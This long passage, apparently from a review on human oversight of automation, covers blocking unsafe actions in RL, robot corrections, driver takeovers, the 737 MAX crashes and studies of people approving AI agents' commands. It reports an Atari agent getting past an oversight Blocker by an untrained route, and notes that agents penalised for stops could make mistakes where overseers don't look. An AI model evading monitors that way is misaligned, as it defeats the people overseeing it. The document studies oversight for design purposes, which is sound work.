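MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that a machine should interpret feedback as a comparison with its current behaviour, so that "good" means "do more of this than you do now" and "bad" means "do less". Reinforcement learning researchers call such a comparison the advantage of an action, which is the action's value minus the value of what the learner would normally do.

Correction rates are therefore hard to interpret. If an overseer stops her agent twice as often in June as in May, the agent may have got worse, or she may have come to expect more of it. A designer could find out which only by showing her some of May's actions again.

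### Blocking an action before it happens

In all these experiments, people could punish a machine only after it made a mistake. That is acceptable when mistakes are harmless, as in the game about cake. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a person could keep a machine from making certain mistakes even once while it learned to play Atari games.

A person watched every frame for the first four and a half hours and replaced any catastrophic move with a safe one before it took effect. The machine also received a penalty for each catastrophic move it attempted. The researchers then trained a second program, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over from them. They set its threshold for blocking low at first, so that it blocked many harmless moves, and raised it until the machine could learn the game.

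They had to invent the catastrophes, since nobody minds if a machine loses at Atari:

- In Pong, the machine's paddle must not come near the bottom of the screen.
- In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level.

With no oversight, the machines caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When a person and then the Blocker oversaw them, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker even stopped a machine that had been rewarded for causing catastrophes. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one in every 200 frames to one in every 10,000.

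Saunders and colleagues also tried penalizing the machine for catastrophic moves without blocking them. This reduced the moves but did not eliminate them. In Pong, even a machine that had mastered the game made a catastrophic move about once every 100 games. It rarely encountered the danger by then, so it gradually forgot how to avoid it and had to relearn. An agent that has behaved well for months may likewise still need a person or program that can block its actions.

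The first Road Runner Blocker initially worked but later failed. The machine could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level than by going on to the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the machine found another by chance. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the Coyote, a scene unlike those in the Blocker's training. Its death rate rose almost to that of a machine with no oversight.

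The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mislabeled frames among the 20,000 that had trained the Blocker. After retraining, the average death rate was 20 times lower. Two of the researchers had done the blocking, so these mistakes were made by experts in a game slowed down to suit them. Untrained people would probably make more, although the task required little skill. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a person could see coming and prevent at the last moment. Many real mistakes aren't like that. A bad contract, for example, may not do any damage until months after the last chance to block it.

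### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues give a formula for the time a person has to spend watching:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds to judge each observation, saw one attempted catastrophe in every 166 observations, and had to label 120 of them before the Blocker worked:

0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

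These figures come from a machine that was still making many mistakes. Once it had learned to avoid them, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. At 0.8 seconds per observation, a person would then need about 110 days without sleep to collect 120 examples (0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds), and those examples would teach a single rule about where not to put a paddle. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with dangerous ledges in many rooms, the paper's estimate was at least a year.

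The better an agent behaves, the longer a person must watch it to collect enough mistakes to train a Blocker. Saunders and colleagues suggest deliberately searching for catastrophes, or calling the person only when the agent reaches an unfamiliar situation. The second option would suit a non-expert with other things to do, but it depends on detecting unfamiliar situations reliably. In Road Runner, the person should have been called back when the agent reached the corner of the screen.

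### Pushing a robot's arm

People can also redirect a robot by taking hold of it. This seems well suited to non-experts because they don't have to translate what they want into a command, but a push can change several things at once. If a robot is carrying coffee over a laptop and its owner pushes the arm 20 cm to the side, she may also lower the cup by 5 cm or tilt it.

A robot that learns from corrections typically describes its movements by a few features, such as a cup's height, its angle and its distance from a laptop, and gives each a weight. Suppose a woman pushes the robot to move her coffee further from the laptop and accidentally lowers the cup. The robot can compare the new path with the old one and adjust the weight of every feature that changed. It would then correctly learn that she wants the coffee further from the laptop, but wrongly infer that she also wants it lower. The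 next time, she has to correct the height, and that push may disturb another feature.

Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, proposed that the robot should work out which single feature the person most likely meant to change, and adjust only that one. Someone who wants the cup both lower and further away therefore has to push twice. The extra push seems worthwhile because most people can't push a mechanical arm in exactly one direction, but the method wouldn't help if what the person cares about isn't among the robot's features.

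### Correcting a robot in words

People can single out one thing to change more easily with words than with a push. *No, to the Right* (Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2023) tested a system that let people correct a robot arm mid-task with phrases such as "tilt down a little bit" or "towards the blue marker".

The person also steered the arm with a small joystick, and her words determined what the joystick did. After she said "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing the joystick moved the arm along the path for that task. If the book reached the shelf at the wrong angle, she could say "tilt down a little bit", and the joystick would then tilt the gripper. A button cancelled the latest correction. The arm moved only while she pushed the joystick, so she could stop it by letting go, even if the system had misunderstood her.

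The 12 participants were university students, four of whom had operated a robot remotely before. They practiced once with each of three systems, then used all three for jobs such as opening a drawer or watering a plant (with marbles instead of water). One system took an initial instruction and then worked alone, another gave people a joystick but didn't accept corrections, and the third accepted corrections. People grasped objects, moved them and finished tasks significantly more often with the third system, and preferred it on six of seven measures. In one watering attempt, the robot knocked over the cup while working alone.

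That is an encouraging result for people with so little practice, but the comparison doesn't show how much the words contributed. Some participants abandoned the task's own controls almost at once and did most of the task through corrections, moving the arm along one axis at a time. Cui and colleagues say these people had turned the system into "a glorified end-effector control". For them, labelled buttons might have worked as well as words.

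The system also couldn't interpret "undo that" or "no, the other way", because it processed each phrase without reference to earlier ones. These are among the first things a person is likely to say when a correction goes wrong. It matched every phrase to the closest one in its training data, so it had no obvious way to signal that it couldn't interpret one. People also disagreed about whether "rotate" and "tilt" referred to their own viewpoint or the robot's, as happens with "left" and "right".

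### Robots that arrive already trained

Sophie and the Atari players started out knowing almost nothing, but a robot bought today may already be able to do most of its job. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can handle boxes but makes mistakes with products it has never seen, and has to learn about them from the people it works with. The paper examines how people's corrections depend on how capable the robot is and how easily they can read its movements.

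The numbers from Sophie's kitchen shouldn't be applied to more capable robots, which need less guidance. If people judge a machine against what they expect of it, as MacGlashan and colleagues found, they may also correct small slips by a good robot that they would ignore in a clumsy one. Other difficulties don't depend on the robot's skill. A push still moves a cup in more than one direction, and a lack of correction is still uninformative if nobody is watching.

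*Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025) proposes using interactive reinforcement learning in classrooms, with a robot that learns directly from a child's guidance. The main aim is for the child to learn by teaching, so the robot's need for a lot of correction may be an advantage, though it would be a drawback in a robot built for a practical task such as carrying coffee.

Designers could train people instead of changing the machine, but the benefit may not last. In *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021), novices taught a robot by demonstration, and some saw a score for how well they taught. The scores improved their demonstrations, but they retained little of the improvement once the scores were gone. Feedback that stays on the screen would probably help more than training beforehand.

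### What a designer may infer

Suppose the woman with the inbox presses stop just after her agent deletes the landlord's message. The agent can safely infer that it should stop, but it can't tell whether she objects to this deletion, to one a few seconds earlier, or to deleting anything from a named person. She may even have pressed stop only because she remembered that she needs an old receipt. If the agent adopts a rule such as "never delete mail from people", it may leave half the job undone and never find out that it guessed wrong.

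The agent could pause, offer to restore the last few messages, and ask whether the problem was this message, messages like it, or something else. The user can answer without any technical knowledge, and her answer distinguishes meanings that Sophie's players had to express with a single signal. Until she answers, the agent should treat the stop only as evidence about its last few actions. It should give less weight to a reward, which may only be encouragement, and almost none to silence unless it has good evidence that she was reading.

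A designer should also be careful about using stops as penalties. The Road Runner machine kept trying things until it found a way of dying that the Blocker didn't recognise, though it wasn't trying to deceive anyone. An agent that loses points whenever its overseer presses stop can reduce its losses by making fewer mistakes or by making them where she doesn't look. It is safer for the stop command to halt the agent without affecting its score, and for the agent to learn what she wanted from the answer she gives afterwards.

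## Driving and flight: stopping under time pressure and ambiguity

When a car is heading for an obstacle, the driver's first command has to be quick and right, because there is no time for the car to ask what she objected to, as an inbox agent could. Carmakers have for years sold cars that steer and brake themselves but still need a driver to step in, and airliners flew on autopilot long before that. As a result, the largest body of evidence on people who supervise automation and may have only seconds to act comes from drivers and pilots.

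That evidence is an imperfect guide to how non-experts would handle AI agents. Drivers hold licences and pilots practise emergencies in simulators. Neither has to learn the stop command, and every driver has pressed a brake pedal many thousands of times. Most drivers are still non-experts in how the automation works. They can judge the situation more easily than someone watching an agent manage an inbox, but they have less time, and stopping can be dangerous.

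### How quickly drivers take over

A takeover is the moment a person resumes control from an automated system. With Level 2 automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. With Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car signals her to take over. Takeover time runs from the alarm, or from the event that requires action, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

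*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean of the average takeover times from 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 76 metres. People took about a fifth as long to stop a robot arm in Sugimoto's experiment.

The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45. This describes the spread between experimental conditions, not between individual drivers, and much of it came from the situations people faced. Some studies tested the same factor both ways, which allows a fairer comparison:

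| Comparison within a study | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Looking at something hands-free | +0.29 s |
| An alarm instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |

Drivers took over more slowly when they had more time. Takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations, such as a collision no more than 8 seconds away, and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and settle into position first, so takeover time partly measures what people choose to do. If a user takes 12 seconds to pause an inbox agent, its designer can't tell whether the user needed that long or saw no reason to hurry.

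Drivers holding a phone or tablet travel about 37 metres further at 100 km/h before taking control, partly because they have to put the device down and reach for the wheel. Age made no clear difference. Older people have slower reflexes, but they may compensate by driving more cautiously.

Like the robot stopping distances, these averages leave out anyone who never responded, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their results can't show how much time is safe. Nearly all the studies also used simulators, where a crash hurts nobody, and most tested the same people in more than one condition, so drivers who had already taken over would expect to do so again.

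In some of the studies, people with little time took over quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Nearly every event in these experiments called for a takeover, so we can learn almost nothing about false stops from the takeover times.

### Alarms and silent failures

An alarm alerts the overseer that something needs doing, which leaves her to choose a command and give it in time. A silent failure is an error with no alarm or visible sign, so she has to notice and judge it herself.

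Alarms seem to make only a small difference to how fast drivers respond. Within studies that compared the two conditions, adding an alarm saved 0.58 seconds on average. Across different studies, drivers with an alarm took longer than those without one (2.75 seconds against 2.40). The alarm did not cause this delay, since experiments with alarms tended to give drivers something else to do, while those without alarms tended to have them watch the road.

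Whether an alarm is seen, heard or felt matters more than its wording or direction. In the few studies that compared them, drivers took back control about 1.4 seconds sooner after a sound or vibration than after a visual signal alone. A driver watching a film can easily miss a visual signal, and a user can also miss an agent's warning if it is only an icon turning red in another browser tab.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, distinguish a malfunction, in which the system stops working as intended, from a limit its makers have declared, such as being unable to detect certain objects. The manual may warn the driver about such a limit, but the car gives no signal when it reaches one, so she may see an object and have no sign that the car hasn't detected it.

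Even a driver who is watching for hazards may act later when the car is driving. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people began their first relevant manoeuvre later and came closer to a collision when the automation was on than when they drove themselves. When driving manually, most of them acted in anticipation of the hazard.

### Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel

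Carmakers try to keep drivers ready by checking that they look at the road and hold the wheel. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor of Volvo Cars and his colleagues ran three experiments with 106 drivers on a Swedish test track to find out whether that is enough. All the drivers worked for Volvo, but none developed automation or drove test cars for a living.

Each person spent half an hour supervising a car that drove almost faultlessly behind another car at up to 70 km/h. Then the car in front swerved, revealing an obstacle in the lane, either a full rubbish bag or an inflatable car. The driver had about three seconds before impact, though the obstacle had been briefly visible from a bend more than ten seconds earlier.

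In the first experiment, 30 people received only brief instructions to supervise the car, which braked for the obstacle by itself. Only six steered away, and just one did so before the car braked. During the drive, 11 of the 30 looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

In the second, 16 people read a two-page manual on the driver's responsibility and the car's limits, and the car reminded them to look ahead if they didn't. The reminders kept everyone from looking away for more than eight seconds. This time the car did not brake, and five of the 16 hit the bag. All five were looking ahead throughout the last five seconds, but none had a hand on the wheel.

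The third experiment added half an hour of classroom training with videos. The 60 participants learned that the car would not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer. Half of them also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of the 30 in that group crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who only had to look ahead. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that holding the wheel helped. Seven of the nine who crashed had their hands on the wheel in the seconds beforehand.

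Across the second and third experiments, 21 of 76 people (28%) hit the obstacle. Many said afterwards that they had trusted the car to deal with it, or had realised too late that it wouldn't. One explained, "I thought that the car would brake or stop, thus I did not act." On a seven-point scale, people who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who didn't.

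Pipkorn and colleagues later used video to time the reactions of the same 76 drivers. Those who crashed generally reacted later at every step, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking, and some hit the obstacle without touching the wheel. Only people who reported high trust crashed. The drivers rated their trust after the event, though, so some may have been explaining what they had just done.

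Attention still mattered, as six of the 16 drivers who crashed in the third experiment glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who didn't crash. The study had no group who drove the route themselves, so we can't say how many people would have hit a bag that appeared three seconds ahead of them without automation. The drivers also knew they were on a test track with a safety driver on board, and two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene.

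Even so, the experiments show that a person can watch a problem develop and not use a simple, familiar control within reach because she believes the machine will act. A designer who checks only that the user has the agent's log open can't tell whether she will intervene, just as a camera that checks where a driver is looking can't show whether the driver will brake or steer.

### What takeover training changes

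In the meta-analysis, people took over about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. That is a large gain for so little practice, but the second takeover usually came in the same session or repeated the same scenario. Drivers also responded about half a second faster when they could predict the alarm, such as when it came at regular intervals. So some of the gain probably came from knowing what was about to happen, which a driver won't know after six months without an alarm.

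Experience with one fault may not prepare a driver for another. Halfway through Victor's second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did not stop it. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag, despite this earlier evidence that the car could make mistakes. Victor and colleagues suggest that the drivers may have learned only about drifting, or that 15 minutes of faultless driving may have restored their trust.

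Their classroom training was similarly disappointing: 27% of trained people crashed, compared with 31% of those who had only read the manual. The comparison is imperfect because the groups differed in size and some of the trained drivers met a different obstacle. But a day to two weeks beforehand, the trained drivers had been told almost exactly what would happen. Half an hour of experience with a car that made no mistakes seems to have persuaded them more than being taught that it would make them.

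Training may help more when it teaches people to recognise the conditions in which a system fails. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to identify predictable failures, then tested them on both predictable and unpredictable ones. Before the predictable failures, the drivers changed where they looked, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than they did for the unpredictable ones. All the drivers were trained, so the study can't show how untrained drivers would have done. It suggests that a lesson such as "the agent often misreads messages with attachments" would be more useful than "the agent sometimes makes mistakes", although neither would help with a fault the teacher didn't foresee.

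### Pressing the wrong pedal

After the car had stopped in front of the obstacle in Victor's first experiment, the experimenters asked the driver who had fallen asleep to brake, and the driver pressed the accelerator by mistake.

Researchers call this pedal misapplication. The driver notices the problem and correctly decides to brake, but presses the accelerator instead. If she believes her foot is on the brake, her natural response when the car surges forward is to press harder, which makes the car accelerate more.

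Drivers rarely press the accelerator when they mean to brake. *Pedal Misapplication Study* (Ekambaram, Frox and colleagues, 2023) cites an official estimate of about 16,000 such crashes a year in the United States, or 44 a day. If 200 million American drivers each brake 50 times a day, that is one crash for about every 230 million uses of the brake. Many more slips must end without a crash, but few commands can be as reliable in ordinary use. The error rate is surely higher when something has just startled the driver, but nobody can calculate it from crash records, because they omit the emergencies in which drivers pressed the right pedal.

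NHTSA (2012), the US road-safety agency, found 2,411 of these crashes in North Carolina police reports from 2004 to 2008. More than half happened in car parks or driveways. Drivers under 20 held just over 3% of licences but had nearly 18% of the crashes. Drivers over 85 also had a share of crashes about five times their share of licences, while for drivers between 35 and 54 it was only about half. Inexperience can't fully explain this pattern, because the oldest drivers have had the most practice at braking. Specialists who retrain drivers told the agency that people of any age who made these errors tended to score poorly on tests of planning and self-control.

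Professional drivers also confuse the pedals. Ekambaram and colleagues report 244 pedal-confusion incidents on London buses between April 2010 and January 2022, with 75 injuries. In their own sample of 43 British crashes, about half happened as the driver first set off. In those cases the driver was probably surprised after pressing the wrong pedal, when the car leapt forward, and then had a second or two to realise that their own foot was the cause.

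Many drivers who press the wrong pedal never realise it, and they often tell investigators that they were pressing the brake, so the true number of cases is hard to know. When US officials examined complaints that Teslas had accelerated by themselves, they found that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal in every crash with usable data, according to Electrek, a trade site. People who give a wrong command may therefore sincerely report that the machine disobeyed them, and a company that relies on users' complaints will misdiagnose the fault.

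More warnings about the pedals would do little to help drivers who already know which is which. Some newer cars limit hard acceleration towards an obstacle, and new London buses have a light that shows which pedal the driver is pressing. Software makers could borrow both ideas. An agent's "approve" and "stop" buttons shouldn't sit side by side or swap places between screens, and the agent could show which command it received before it does anything irreversible.

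People also sometimes stop the machine without meaning to. Users interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described turning the wheel slightly to show that they were holding it, and accidentally switching off the automation. The wheel served both to confirm the driver's grip and to stop the automation. A driver who doesn't notice that the automation is off may then wait for the car to steer round the next bend.

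### Several alerts at once

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Unlike a driver with a rubbish bag in front of her, the pilots had to work out what the problem was while dealing with several warnings at once.

The aircraft had a function called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the stabilizer, a part of the tail. It acted when either of two sensors showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS acted again five seconds later. A separate pair of cutout switches stopped MCAS altogether, but they also disabled the switches on the control wheel, so the pilots then had to move the stabilizer by hand.

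*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, examined how Boeing had judged the risk of unwanted stabilizer movement. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it at once, and follow the procedure they had memorised. Official guidance allowed those assumptions, and Boeing relied on them to rate the hazard "major", two grades below "catastrophic".

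Boeing had tested this with pilots in a simulator, but the test moved the stabilizer without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause it to move. The pilots in the simulator therefore had only one symptom to interpret. In the real flights, the sensor also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

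Three crews met the fault, and each responded differently:

- On the Lion Air flight before the first crash, the captain used the cutout switches, turned the system back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and cut it out again. The crew moved the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight and landed.
- The next crew to fly that aircraft reversed the movement again and again, more than 20 times in six minutes, but did not fully reverse the last few.
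- The Ethiopian Airlines crew used the cutout switches, but before they had brought the stabilizer all the way back, so they still had to pull hard to stay level. Half a minute before the crash, the flight data fit the switches being on again. The pilots briefly moved the nose up, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down.

The second Lion Air crew reversed the automation's actions when they needed to stop it. The Ethiopian crew stopped it before they had finished reversing its actions, which took away the easier way to reverse them. Each crew's commands made sense individually, but the combination and order were wrong, and the right order depended on knowing which fault they had.

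The first crew's captain switched the system back on and found out whether it was the cause. A stop that is easy to undo can help an overseer diagnose a problem, as long as the next action won't be disastrous.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts would affect pilots' responses. It recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a fault could set off, that regulators develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots' responses, and that aircraft show pilots more clearly which action comes first. Three trained crews did not behave as the safety assessment had assumed, but the evidence came from preliminary accident reports on a handful of flights, which isn't enough to determine how much the alerts contributed compared with training, experience or the design of the system. Information alone may not have been enough to prevent the second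 crash, since regulators had issued new instructions after the first, including one to leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight.

Agent developers could easily repeat the simulator's omission. Suppose an inbox agent loses its connection halfway through a job. It might delete the wrong messages, show a warning that the mailbox is full, list some messages twice and ask the user to log in again. A test that shows people only the wrong deletion will overestimate how many of them press stop, because in real use many will log in first.

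### Watching for something rare

An overseer has nothing to do most of the time. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long radar operators could usefully watch for submarines. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial one small step each second, and press a key when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour, and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and still disagree about how much of it comes from people becoming less able to see the signal and how much from their becoming less ready to report it.

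People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, even when they aren't tired. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in 100 did, they missed 30%. In later experiments, the same group traced most of the change to the criterion, since people who seldom found anything became quicker to conclude that nothing was there.

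The stopping rule from signal detection theory shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the woman with the inbox still has a d′ of 2.49 and considers a miss 36 times as bad as a false stop, but weeks of good behaviour have convinced her that the agent errs once in 10,000 actions, not once in 100. The evidence she needs before stopping rises about a hundredfold. The share of harmful actions she catches would fall from 80% to about 15%, and the share of safe actions she stops would fall from 5% to about 0.02%. This is sensible if she is right about the agent, but if it still errs once in 100 actions, she will miss more than eight in ten of its mistakes even though she reads every entry.

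Reminders to pay attention would not change that, because her attention hasn't slipped. Staged errors might, if they continued after the tutorial. *Prepared for the expected but unready for the unexpected* (Massironi, Petilli and colleagues, 2025) reports that expectations also affected people's responses in a virtual driving task. They braked more slowly when their expectations about distractions were wrong, though they kept to their lane more precisely.

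### Too little time, unclear evidence or an unexpected fault

A driver who reacts too slowly, a pilot who follows the wrong checklist and a supervisor who trusts the car too much make different errors and need different help, even though all three look from outside like people who failed to stop a machine.

When time is short, an overseer has to decide on less evidence, which lowers her d′. She misses harmful actions if she waits for more evidence and makes more false stops if she doesn't. She will probably also fall back on the command she knows best, which for a driver is the brake, even when steering would be better. The remedy is to give her more time. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors over more sophisticated alarms, and an inbox agent could delay each deletion by a minute.

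Unclear evidence also lowers d′, which can raise both misses and false stops. But the 737 MAX crews knew from the first seconds that something was wrong, and had trouble deciding what to do about it. An overseer in that position may stop a part of the system that is working, or undo one symptom after another. Extra time helps her only if she can use it to find out which problem caused the others and which command to give first.

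When nobody expects a fault, overseers miss more faults and make fewer false stops, so an overseer who isn't looking for trouble can appear admirably calm. Her main problem is failing to see that there is a choice to make, rather than choosing the wrong command, so a longer menu or a bigger button can't help. Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either build automation that doesn't rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the car is only assisting her.

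Ambiguity about whether to intervene can turn into time pressure. The drivers in Victor's study had more than ten seconds from their first glimpse of the obstacle, but many of those who crashed spent that time assuming the car would handle it. By the time they saw that it wouldn't, they had little time left to act. Researchers who recorded only the late braking would have attributed it to slow reactions.

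A designer can find out which difficulty matters most by showing different groups of users the same mistake. One group gets an extra 30 seconds before the deletion takes effect, another gets a plain explanation of what the agent is about to delete, and a third hears beforehand that the agent sometimes deletes personal mail. If only the third group does much better than people who get no help, the designer should work on what users believe about the agent rather than on the stop button.

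## Controlled studies of people supervising software agents

A ticket-booking agent's mistake is usually harder to see than a rubbish bag in the road. To catch it, the person supervising the agent may have to remember that she asked for a Friday train and notice that the page shows Thursday's prices.

A person supervising an agent can watch it and step in when something looks wrong, approve each step before the agent takes it, approve a plan at the start, or check the finished work. Researchers have tested all four approaches with people, although many of their participants were programmers or worked for technology companies.

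### Fewer problems or better corrections

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of supervising an agent that operates a computer. The strategies differed in how they divided work between person and agent and in how closely the person stayed involved. Forty-eight participants used them on live websites. The researchers separately measured how often the agent did something problematic and how often people corrected such problems once they could see them.

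The choice of supervision strategy affected how often the agent took problematic actions more reliably than it affected how well people corrected them. When people supervised through a plan, the agent took fewer of these actions, but people did not become correspondingly better at correcting the ones that remained.

Suppose an agent does something problematic in 40 of 100 tasks when its user simply watches, and she corrects half of these problems, so 20 remain uncorrected. If approving a plan first cuts the number of problems to 20 and she still corrects half, only 10 remain, although she is no better at intervening. Without approving a plan first, she would have to correct 30 of the 40 problems, or 75%, to get the same result.

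The lower rate of problems doesn't prove that people spotted bad plans. An agent that has to write out its steps in advance may make fewer mistakes whether or not anyone reads them. Plans could also be easier to judge because nothing is happening yet. Someone reviewing a plan to clean up her inbox has time to notice "delete all mail older than two years" and remove it. Her review can't catch problems that only arise once the agent is carrying out the plan.

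Chen and colleagues found that people with the controls to intervene did not always use them. Intervention also depended on whether they recognized that a risky moment called for a decision. The Volvo drivers who watched a bag approach and waited for the car to brake had the same difficulty. Chen's participants did not consistently prefer any one strategy, and their ratings differed most clearly on trust, which varied with the situation.

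### When people take over from a web agent

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded what people do when they can step in at any moment. Twenty people each did 20 tasks with an agent in a web browser, and they could pause the agent, do some steps themselves and hand control back. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding used BMWs and comparing the mileage of the first two, and each person chose the other ten. The researchers call the collection of 400 tasks CowCorpus.

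People took an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in a set task, and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in a task of their own. (The paper also gives a total of 1,476 human steps, about three times what those averages imply, so the exact share is uncertain.) Their reasons for stepping in went well beyond mistakes:

- The agent had done something wrong or too early, such as choosing a location filter before finishing a product search, or it was repeating the same useless action.
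- The agent's choice didn't match what the person wanted. Sometimes it had ignored an instruction, such as a price limit of $100 for shoes.
- The web page was too awkward for the agent, for instance because of a drop-down menu or a test meant to keep out robots.

Some people didn't realise they had a preference, such as for a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent's choice. The theory of the off-switch game mostly assumes that a person knows what she wants and only has to reveal it, but these people worked out part of their goal by watching the agent get it wrong. An interface that accepts a redirect only at the start would have helped them little.

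Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four styles. "Hands-off" users rarely intervened, while "hands-on" users intervened often and swapped control back and forth. "Collaborative" users stepped in earlier and briefly, then consistently handed control back. "Takeover" users waited until late in the task and usually finished it themselves. These differences are useful to designers, but the number of styles is partly the researchers' choice, because they set the sorting method to find four groups. With 20 participants, the groups average only five members.

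We also can't tell from these styles who supervised well, because nobody planted errors in the tasks or marked which of the agent's steps needed correcting. A hands-off user may have correctly judged that the agent needed no correction, or may have stopped reading.

The researchers used the recordings to train models to predict when a person would intervene, so that an agent could ask for help at that point. The trained models were 61% to 63% better at this than the untrained ones, and in a later test people rated agents that used the predictions 36.8% more useful. But a model trained on when people stepped in will also learn to stay quiet where they missed something. One of the paper's scores has another oddity. It rates a prediction by

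score = σ(C − 0.2 × Σd²) ÷ σ(1)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, C is 1 if the model predicts an intervention at exactly the right step and 0 otherwise, and d is how many steps early each false prediction came. A model that never predicts an intervention scores 0.68. One that predicts it a single step early, and not again, scores 0.62. For someone whose agent is about to buy the wrong shoes, a warning one step early is surely better than none.

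### Approving one command at a time

Requiring approval before every step seems safer than having people watch an agent work, because nothing happens until they agree. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an experiment on this with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a study of Anthropic's coding agent. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the command shown in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only the display changed, so approving it did no harm.

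Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous prompt. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured, according to ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由*, a Japanese trade report. About 17% refused when the prompt came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but people who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach the fiftieth.

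Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It compared the testers with a program that checks each of the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic made this program the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August. In the comparison, the program blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), but that figure alone doesn't show how well it distinguishes dangerous commands from safe ones, since a program that blocked everything would score 100%.

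The testers could have added little to the program's protection. They refused only six of the 116 commands it let through, so requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6% instead of 89.0%. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the program's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Six is a small number, but it suggests that people had even more trouble with the commands that fooled the program than with the others.

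The low rate of refusals may be due more to people's expectations than to their ability to recognize threats. In 2026 a programmer published a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 of their decisions. The players knew that some commands were threats, and about 34% were. They missed a third of the threats overall but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones. So people caught about 88% of such commands when looking for them, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, where one clearly dangerous command appeared among otherwise routine prompts.

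The comparison is rough because the two sets of commands were different and people who choose to play a game about computer security are probably better at it than most. Still, the earlier stopping rule predicts a large gap, since someone who expects one threat in 50 prompts needs about 25 times as much evidence before refusing as someone who expects one in three.

About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five of the safe commands. When a command deleted files the software could easily rebuild, players blocked it 45% of the time, presumably because it looked like a command that wipes a disk.

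The command players missed most often was "npm run analyze", which looked harmless. It runs whatever script a project has stored under the name "analyze", and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. Players approved it 64.7% of the time, even though the agent's log displayed the script just above the prompt. A user would face the same problem if an inbox agent asked for permission to "apply rule 7". To judge the request, the user would need to know what rule 7 contains, and the agent may have rewritten it since the user last looked.

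People may pay more attention when approving a plan than when approving a single command. ITmedia reports that in everyday use, people reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes and 3% of its individual permission requests. But people may reject a plan just to add a detail. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite a study by He and colleagues, which found that involving people in planning did not lead them to trust an agent appropriately.

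### How often an agent should ask

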